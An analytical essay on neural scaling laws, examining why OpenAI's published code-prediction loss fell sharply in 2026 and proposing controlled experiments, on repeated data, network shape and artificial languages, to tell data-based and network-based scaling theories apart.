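OpenAI's loss began to fall quickly in February 2026, but neither ECI nor METR's own index, MCI, has a break at that point. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) describes the method behind MCI. On 5 December three METR researchers offered a possible explanation, which Techkoll summarizes. Models differ both in how well they predict text and in how much they gain from writing more of it, for example by reasoning at length before they answer.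 Both indices let models write freely, so they reflect both abilities, and the balance between the two has varied over time in OpenAI's models.

This could explain a steady index if longer output brought large gains while the loss was flat and smaller gains once the loss began to fall. METR published the idea as a note, a format for unfinished work that gets less review than its reports.

Earlier capability trends give it some support. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread begun in 2024, nostalgebraist observes that the slope of ECI roughly doubled for OpenAI in mid-to-late 2024, when reasoning models arrived, and for Anthropic in late 2025. Neither date matches the break in OpenAI's loss. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* also dates an acceleration to the arrival of reasoning models, but finds none in an index built from WeirdML V2, a test that gives a model five attempts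 to submit working code without outside tools.

A test that strictly limits output would check METR's explanation more directly. If the explanation is right, the scores of OpenAI's models should follow their pretraining loss, improving little from GPT-4 to GPT-5.2 and rapidly in 2026.

### What could have caused the drop

Better training methods are one possible explanation. Kaplan writes that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth in model capabilities in recent years, and that most of the Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. It is therefore plausible that OpenAI's methods improved too, but this does not explain why the improvements would take effect there so suddenly.

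gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, a thread on the forum LessWrong, offers an explanation for the timing. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, which gw calls common knowledge. Around March 2026 it finished a model code-named Spud, which its president, Greg Brockman, described as two years of research coming to fruition at once. OpenAI could then apply the accumulated improvements together and use computing power that it had been unable to put into pretraining. Five or six months passed between Spud and the model behind GPT-6.2 Astra, enough for another large run, since outsiders estimate that such runs take three to four months.

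gw does not claim to know that this is what happened, but calls it the hypothesis to beat and criticizes METR for leaving it out. It accounts for both the flat stretch and its end, and for the weaker break at Anthropic, which had no comparable backlog. It combines better methods with larger runs, so it does not show how much each contributed.

If the drop was mostly a backlog, the decline should slow once OpenAI has used it up. From GPT-4 to the unreleased model, the loss fell by an average of about 0.05 a year. At that rate, OpenAI would need about eight months to lower the loss from 0.732 to 0.70, the upper end of the range where Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities. At METR's rate of 0.156 a year, it would need about two and a half months.

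The way loss was measured could also have affected the curve. OpenAI changed its tokenizer, the program that divides text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and Don't Worry About the Vase mentions a concern that the published figures may not correct for this. If the new tokenizer split the same code into 5 percent fewer tokens, GPT-4o's loss of 0.904 would correspond to 0.859 per old token, and the graph would hide a real improvement on GPT-4.

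That would not explain why the loss stayed flat from GPT-4o to GPT-5.2 or why it fell in 2026. A change of tokenizer alone could lower the loss from 0.902 to 0.76 only if it split the code into about 19 percent more tokens.

The philosopher Toby Ord suspects the graph's shape is an artefact. Mowshowitz doubts it, but notes that OpenAI admits the sample of code is small. A small sample makes each loss less certain, but much of that error should cancel when models are compared on the same text, so a drop that continued over several models is unlikely to be noise.

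A greater concern is that the sample contains only code. Raschka mentions that developers still adjust the share of code in the training data. If OpenAI raised that share in 2026, its models could have become much better at predicting code without improving as much on other text. A second series on ordinary prose would settle this.

### How better data and designs move the coefficient

The best public measurement of how much methods have improved comes from small models. For *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) chose a published model recipe and a public text collection to represent each year from 2019 to 2025. They trained models on different combinations of recipe and text, with up to 10^19 operations, about a ten-millionth of the 10^26 that Kaplan mentions. Because the training text varied, they could not compare losses fairly and compared scores on ten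 relatively easy benchmarks instead.

At the largest budget, better data made training 12.0 times as efficient, and better models made it 3.7 times as efficient. These gains were mostly independent, since adding the effects of data and model explained 88 percent of the variation in scores. A developer who adopted both would therefore need roughly 1/44 of the compute for the same result.

A gain in training efficiency lowers the coefficient of a scaling law. If the reducible loss is a·C^(−1/6), where C is compute, as in *Neural Scaling Universality*, then making training g times as efficient divides a by g^(1/6), because C operations now reach the loss that previously required g·C. If the benchmark gains carried over to loss, better data would have lowered the coefficient by 34 percent, better models by 20 percent, and both together by 47 percent.

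The coefficient may have changed less for large models. Patel and Han suggest that careful filtering matters most for small models, which have little capacity to spare. If the gain shrinks as compute grows, the old and new lines converge, and better data also makes the slope shallower. Patel and Han add that new model designs probably contributed most by making larger training runs possible, which a comparison at 10^19 operations cannot measure.

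### The plot that would test the law

Scaling laws relate loss to compute rather than time. Published losses can stay flat over time because a company stopped adding compute, because it used better methods to make models cheaper instead of stronger, or because loss stopped following the law. For example, if GPT-4o reached GPT-4's loss with much less compute, the law's coefficient fell, but a graph of loss against time would show no progress.

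The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) fitted a power law plus a constant to the losses of models trained with the same methods as GPT-4 but at most a ten-thousandth of the compute. Shortly after GPT-4's training began, OpenAI used this fit to predict the model's final loss on its internal code, and the prediction was highly accurate. This is strong evidence that the power law held up to GPT-4's scale, because OpenAI made the prediction before training finished and changed little except scale.

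Raschka asks for the 2026 series to be plotted against training operations. That would help, but the plot would still mix models made with different methods, each of which has its own line. Distinguishing the explanations would also require smaller models trained with each method, as OpenAI had for GPT-4.

| Explanation | Small runs with the 2026 method | Large runs |
|---|---|---|
| More compute only | Same loss as before | Continue along the old line |
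| Lower coefficient | Lower reducible loss, by a constant percentage | Lie on a lower, parallel line |
| Steeper exponent | Little gain | Gain grows with compute |
| Measurement artefact | Gain depends on the test text or tokenizer | Same |

A backlog of research and a sudden burst of discoveries both lower the coefficient, so even this plot could not be used to tell them apart. OpenAI would also have to disclose when each improvement was ready.

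A compute figure for GPT-4.5 would help test whether the exponent is −1/6. If GPT-4.5 used ten times as much compute as GPT-4, that exponent implies that its reducible loss should be 32 percent lower. The loss fell by 0.034, so GPT-4's reducible loss would have been about 0.107 and the floor about 0.80. But OpenAI's later models have losses below 0.80. If the exponent is right, GPT-4.5 had at most about 3.6 times GPT-4's effective compute, meaning compute multiplied by any gain in efficiency. A larger figure would imply that the run went badly, that the exponent is smaller in magnitude on this code, or that the change of tokenizer distorts the comparison.

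### The unknown floor

Pachocki published the series partly to propose that developers agree not to train past a certain loss until they have reached a milestone in understanding and monitoring their models. One difficulty Pachocki lists is that nobody knows the floor on loss. Floors that other researchers have fitted do not transfer to OpenAI's code and tokenizer.

The table shows how this uncertainty affects the drop from GPT-4's 0.91 to the unreleased model's 0.732, again assuming an exponent of −1/6.

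| Assumed floor | Share of reducible loss removed | Growth in effective compute needed | Further growth needed to reach 0.70 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 percent | 4-fold | 1.3-fold |
| 0.3 | 29 percent | 8-fold | 1.6-fold |
| 0.6 | 57 percent | 170-fold | 5-fold |
| 0.7 | 85 percent | 80,000-fold | impossible to reach |

A limit of 0.70 could therefore be one modest training run away or out of reach. If no test code leaked into the training data, the published losses rule out a floor above 0.732, and each new record lowers that bound. The losses do not show how far below the bound the floor lies.

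Kaplan objects to limits based on loss for other reasons. According to oaoage, Kaplan argues that developers could shift the measured loss by changing how they train or how they format the test, and that a limit on pretraining would push them toward reinforcement learning, which could be more dangerous.

### Did any theory predict the flat stretch or its end?

No theory of neural scaling predicted that OpenAI's loss would stall after GPT-4 or fall quickly in 2026. Training runs had passed the break that Kaplan and colleagues calculated in 2020 before the stall began. Under Hoffmann and colleagues' formula, loss levels off if the supply of text stops growing, as Sutskever feared, but Anthropic's loss kept falling, which makes that an unlikely cause of OpenAI's stall.

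The theories of Maloney and colleagues and of Liu and colleagues both allow the loss to fall faster than the power law near the end of that law's range. The 2026 drop is not clear evidence of such a break, because neither theory gives the scale at which it would occur in language models, and ordinary gains in compute and methods could produce the same drop.

*Neural Scaling Universality* fits the series most easily, because it predicts that better designs and data will change coefficients but not exponents. But it would fit almost any series of losses over time, since it doesn't predict when researchers will improve the coefficient or how much compute a company will buy, and a forecast by date needs both. Chip forecasters had the same problem predicting the pace of their industry.

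The shortage of text could still cause a plateau later. Patel and Han warn that if AI-generated text proves a poor substitute for new human text, the main source of progress in pretraining will stall, because developers can improve a fixed collection of text only so far. They did not test this and see no particular reason to expect it.

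## Experiments that would tell the neural theories apart

Laboratories change many things at once between models, so their published losses cannot show which theory of neural scaling is right. Theories based on the data and theories based on the network predict different results for five controlled experiments, each of which changes one thing at a time.

| Experiment | Data-based theories | Network-based theories |
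|---|---|---|
| Change the text's statistics, keep the model | The exponent changes | Mainly the coefficient changes |
| Remove softmax or flatten the targets | The exponent stays the same | The power law gives way to a faster fall |
| Vary width and depth separately | Only total capacity matters | Width and depth have separate terms |
| Use ten times as much data | Removes 28 to 35 percent of the reducible loss | Removes 54 percent, once predictions are sharp |
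| Repeat the same text | Gains stop at a loss set by the unique text | Further steps help if the text is varied enough |

### Changing the text but not the model

In the formula of Cagnetta and colleagues, the exponent is γ/(2β), where γ describes how quickly more context makes the next token predictable and β describes how quickly correlations weaken with distance. A text with γ = 0.33 and β = 0.9 has an exponent of about 0.18. A second text with the same γ and twice the β would have an exponent of about 0.09. A thousand times as much data would leave 28 percent of the reducible loss for the first text and 53 percent for the second. Under the 1/3 law, it would leave 10 percent for both.

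Researchers can run this test on artificial languages, where the two statistics can be set independently, as Cagnetta and colleagues note. The floor of such a language can also be calculated, which removes a major source of error.

Existing results conflict. When Liu and colleagues trained their toy model on data with a power-law structure, the model's time exponent stayed at 1/3. Barkeshli and colleagues found that the data exponent varied across sequences, but the sequences also differed in how predictable the next step was, which affects whether the 1/3 law applies. A better experiment would change how correlations fall with distance while keeping the next-step predictions equally peaked.

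### Flattening the targets

The data-based theories do not depend on softmax. In a toy model with 128 possible outputs, Liu and colleagues varied the peakedness of the targets over three orders of magnitude. The loss fell almost exponentially with flat targets and approached a power law with peaked ones.

For language, researchers could train a transformer to match a flattened version of another model's next-token probabilities. Distant words would still affect those probabilities, so the data-based theories predict roughly the same exponent as without flattening. If the power law disappeared, that would be hard to explain with those theories.

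If it survived, the result would be less clear, because attention also uses softmax and could still be the bottleneck. So the experiment would also have to limit how sharply attention can focus.

### Building badly shaped networks

Data-based theories usually measure a network's capacity by its number of parameters, which grows as its width squared times its depth. *Neural Scaling Universality* instead gives width and depth separate terms. The table shows how much of the loss due to limited model size would remain under each view for a network that starts with the best shape, assuming an exponent of 1/3 for parameters.

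| Change | Only the parameter count matters | Separate terms |
|---|---|---|
| Twice as wide | 63 percent | 67 percent |
| Twice as deep | 79 percent | 83 percent |
| Eight times as wide | 25 percent | 42 percent |
| Eight times as deep | 50 percent | 71 percent |

Doubling the width or depth barely separates the predictions, but changing either eightfold does. If width and depth contribute separate terms, even an infinitely wide network would keep a third of this loss because of its limited depth.

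Published model families are poorly suited to this test because their designers chose sensible ratios of width to number of layers. *Neural Scaling Universality* estimates that the best ratio for Hoffmann and colleagues' models is about 64, and that ratios from about 20 to 180 change the loss only slightly. Researchers would have to build networks well outside that range. Even if the parameter-count prediction failed, that would not refute the data-based theories, because they could be revised to use a better measure of capacity. Repeating the experiment on two different texts would therefore help, since the network-based theory predicts the same width and depth exponents for both.

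### Early and late training

The two predictions diverge as data increases. With a hundred times more data, the reducible loss would fall to between 42 and 52 percent of its starting value under the exponents of 0.14 to 0.19 that Cagnetta and colleagues derived from text, and to 22 percent under an exponent of 1/3.

*Neural Scaling Universality* proposes that both are right, with the smaller exponents applying early in training, while predictions are flat, and 1/3 applying later. But Liu and colleagues followed single training runs over time, whereas Cagnetta and colleagues compared finished models, each trained on a different amount of text and for many passes. The finished models were not early in training in the ordinary sense, so the proposal works only if a shortage of text had left their predictions flat.

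Researchers could check this by measuring how widely the scores vary in those finished models. If the predictions are already sharply peaked, the reconciliation fails.

A stronger test would train models on much larger amounts of two texts with different statistics and estimate the floors separately. If the reconciliation is right, the exponents should start at different values and both rise to 1/3, with the change occurring at the same sharpness of prediction for both texts rather than after the same amount of text. If the data-based theory is right throughout, the exponents should remain different and change only where the statistics of the text change or the usable context reaches the model's limit.

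### What repeated text can replace

Training on repeated text is the most important test for forecasts of a plateau, because it can show whether the limit comes from the amount of unique data or, as *Neural Scaling Universality* conjectures, the number of training steps.

In an early study, Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, trained more than 400 models with up to 9 billion parameters. One with 8.7 billion parameters read 44 billion tokens four times, and its loss was only 0.5 percent higher than that of the same model trained once on 178 billion tokens. They fitted a formula for the amount of fresh text that would be equally useful:

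D′ = U + 15·U·(1 − e^(−R/15))

Here U is the number of unique tokens and R is the number of epochs after the first. Training for four epochs is equivalent to training on 3.7U fresh tokens, but no amount of repetition is equivalent to more than 16U, so the loss levels off as R grows.

The formula cannot describe a rising loss, although the loss did rise in some of their runs that repeated data many times. They expected that suitable regularization, which discourages memorization, could prevent this.

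Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, directly measured the harm from repeating data. They trained hundreds of models with 15 million to 1 billion parameters on 50 million to 6 billion unique tokens, for up to 16 epochs. Their scaling law counts repeated tokens as fresh ones and adds a penalty for overfitting. In its simplest form, the penalty is proportional to R·N/U, where R is the number of repetitions, N the number of parameters and U the number of unique tokens. The penalty that fit best grew faster than linearly with R, so each extra epoch did more harm than the one before.

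They then tested each formula by using it to choose a model size and number of epochs for 500 million unique tokens and 2 × 10^19 operations. With their own formula, they chose 2.2 billion parameters and 3 epochs, which gave a loss of 2.88. With the formula of Muennighoff and colleagues, they chose 950 million parameters and 7 epochs, which gave a loss of 2.96.

In *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, Chai and Xiong (2026) compared repeated text with fresh text in models of 23 million to 361 million parameters, trained for up to 16 epochs. For each repeated run, they found how much fresh text would have given the same loss. A token in the second epoch was worth 0.87 to 1.02 fresh tokens. By eight epochs, the average value of repeated tokens had fallen to zero or below with 5 training tokens per parameter, but was still about 0.65 with 300.

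The conjecture that training steps are the limit therefore holds well for a second pass over the data, then begins to fail under ordinary training. For 500 million unique tokens, Chai and Xiong's fitted curves reach their lowest loss at 164 million parameters and 5.3 epochs, which takes roughly 40 times the compute of the best single-pass run. Within the range they tested, using more compute than this raises the loss.

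The location of that minimum is not settled. Lovelace and colleagues used the same amount of unique text and still lowered the loss at about eight times as much compute, with a model trained on far fewer tokens per parameter than Chai and Xiong had tried.

Regularization can turn the rise into a plateau. In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) limited their models to 200 million tokens of web text but did not limit compute. With ordinary settings, the best loss was 3.75, and a model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million. They then increased weight decay, which shrinks the parameters slightly at each step, to as much as 30 times its usual strength. With this change, the loss fell steadily with model size toward an estimated limit of 3.43. Averaging the outputs of many separately trained models lowered the estimated limit to 3.17.

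Other studies also found that regularization helps. Lovelace and colleagues found that weight decay ten times the usual strength cut the overfitting penalty by about 70 percent. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, added a second training task that hid random input tokens. Even on top of strong weight decay, this helped as much as having about 1.3 times as much unique text. Liu and colleagues had advised against strong weight decay because sharp predictions need large scores, but that advice came from a theory of training on fresh data.

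Several details of these experiments favour the data-based family:

- **The approach to the plateau.** The gap above 3.43 shrank as the −1.02 power of model size. Bahri and colleagues predict an exponent of −1 when data is the bottleneck, whereas the network-based formula has −1/3. However, the fit used only four model sizes to estimate three constants.
- **The effect of model size.** Xu and colleagues trained models with 72 million to 1.4 billion parameters on 100 to 400 million unique tokens. The loss from having less text grew with model size. A formula that simply adds a model term and a data term, as *Neural Scaling Universality* does, predicts the same loss at every size.
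- **The effect of unique text.** Kim and colleagues estimated the best possible loss for 200 million to 1.6 billion tokens. Its reducible part fell with an exponent of 0.23 to 0.24 under all three training methods, so ten times as much unique text would remove about 42 percent of it.

The last result suggests an inexpensive test of the formula γ/(2β). Researchers could measure γ and β on the same web text and check whether the formula gives 0.23 to 0.24.

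Supporters of the network-based view can reply that 1.6 billion tokens is too small a collection, since leading developers have thousands of times as much. Researchers could test this by repeating Kim and colleagues' experiment with larger and larger collections. As the amount of unique text grows, the best achievable loss should eventually stop depending on it if steps are the limit, but should keep falling along the same power law if data is the limit.

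The order of repetition also matters, and neither family of theories explains this effect. Chai and Xiong found that repeating one portion of the text before moving to the next raised the loss by up to 0.46 bits per byte, even though the models saw every token the same number of times.

### How much data a bend requires

Some of these tests depend on detecting a change in the local exponent. Suppose the exponent changes steadily by 0.1 across the measured range. On a log-log plot, the middle of the curve then differs from a straight line between its ends by only 2.9 percent if the range covers one order of magnitude, and by 8.6 percent if it covers three.

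With ten evenly spaced training runs, such a bend would be three standard errors from zero only if random variation in the reducible loss were at most about 1 percent for runs spanning one order of magnitude, or 3 percent for runs spanning three. For a model with a reducible loss of 0.2, close to Chinchilla's, these limits are errors of about 0.002 and 0.007 in the total loss. A change from 0.19 to 0.33 could be detected equally well with about 1.4 times as much noise.

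Widening the range helps more than adding runs. If the data cover three orders of magnitude instead of one, the test works with three times as much noise. Getting the same benefit from more runs would take about nine times as many. The bend in mammals' metabolic rates was detectable partly because their masses span six orders of magnitude.

These calculations assume that the loss floor is known. Kim and colleagues found that their estimated limits varied by up to 0.02 between random seeds. An error of that size in the floor is 2 percent of a reducible loss of 1 but 10 percent of a reducible loss of 0.2, so it can make a true power law appear to bend.

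Chai and Xiong found that when researchers infer the value of repeated data from a fitted formula, an error of a few thousandths of a bit per byte can change the result substantially where the loss curve is nearly flat. Values read from measured curves rose with the number of tokens per parameter, but values inferred from the formula showed no consistent trend.

### Why broken power laws miss later breaks

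With one break, the formula in *Broken Neural Scaling Laws* is

y = a + b·x^(−c₀)·[1 + (x/d)^(1/f)]^(−c·f)

The constant a is the limit that y approaches, d is the location of the break, c is the change in the exponent, and f sets how gradual the break is. Each further break adds three constants, so a curve with two breaks has nine. With enough breaks the formula can fit any smooth curve, so a good fit is weak evidence that the breaks are real.

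The formula extrapolated better than four simpler ones on 69 percent of image-classification tasks and 75 percent of language tasks. But most of the tests covered the region around a single break, so they do not show that the formula can predict a break far beyond the data.

Under the formula, a sharp break is much harder to detect in advance than a gradual one. Suppose the exponent steepens by 0.2 at a certain scale, and the largest training run is at a tenth of that scale. If the break is gradual, with f = 1, the reducible loss at that run is already 1.9 percent lower than it would be without the break, which careful measurements could detect. If the break is sharp, with f = 0.2, the loss is only 0.00004 percent lower, which is too small a difference for any realistic experiment to find.

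Noise delays detection further. For one task with a break near 415 training examples, *Broken Neural Scaling Laws* needed results up to 720 examples to extrapolate the curve. With noise removed, results up to 415 were enough, so the fit could predict the curve after the break but could not predict the break in advance.

Many different later breaks can fit the same early data, so a forecast should at least include this uncertainty. *Bayesian Neural Scaling Law Extrapolation with Prior-Data Fitted Networks* (2025) observes that most existing methods give a single best estimate. A single curve makes the forecast look more certain than it is.

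### A trial with a known break

A fair trial would use artificial data with a built-in break. Before anyone trained the large models, theorists would predict the break from a description of the data, and other forecasters would predict it from the losses of small models alone.

The model of Maloney and colleagues is a simple starting point because it has a known number of hidden features, M. If the learner is very large and the spectrum of feature importance gives a basic exponent of 0.3, the local exponent is about 0.34 when the number of training examples is a thousandth of M. It rises to 0.40 at a hundredth and 0.60 at a tenth. A theorist who knows the spectrum could calculate where the power law ends, but could not work this out from the losses of small models.

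This first trial would mainly check the method, since Maloney and colleagues have already solved their model. A harder trial would train transformers on an artificial language in which the organizers could separately set the greatest distance over which tokens are correlated and how peaked the next-token probabilities are. The models would train only on newly generated text at a constant learning rate, so the amount of data and the training time would grow together.

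| Change to the language | Data-based prediction | Softmax-based prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Correlations extend twice as far | Break comes after 3.5 times as much data | Break does not move |
| Target scores spread twice as widely | Break does not move | Break comes after 8 times as much data |

The figure of 3.5 is 2^(2β) for β = 0.9, because the usable distance grows as the 1/(2β) power of the data. The figure of 8 is 2^3, because the spread of scores grows as the cube root of training time. Both theories predict that the loss will fall faster after the break, so the location of the break would distinguish them, but its direction would not.

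The organizers would have to keep the two properties separate, since longer correlations could also make the next token more predictable. Supporters of the softmax theory would have to say in advance whether they expect the output layer or attention to be the bottleneck. If they chose attention, they would have to calculate how sharply it must focus, and the factor of 8 might not apply.

Everyone should also agree beforehand on what counts as a break. One reasonable choice is the point where the reducible loss falls 20 percent below the extrapolated power law. The power law would be fitted to small models covering three orders of magnitude, each trained with several random seeds. Forecasters would see results only up to a tenth of the scale at which the organizers expect the break. A prediction within a factor of two would be accurate enough to separate the theories. To pass, a theory would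 also have to locate the break more accurately than a broken power law fitted to the same small models.
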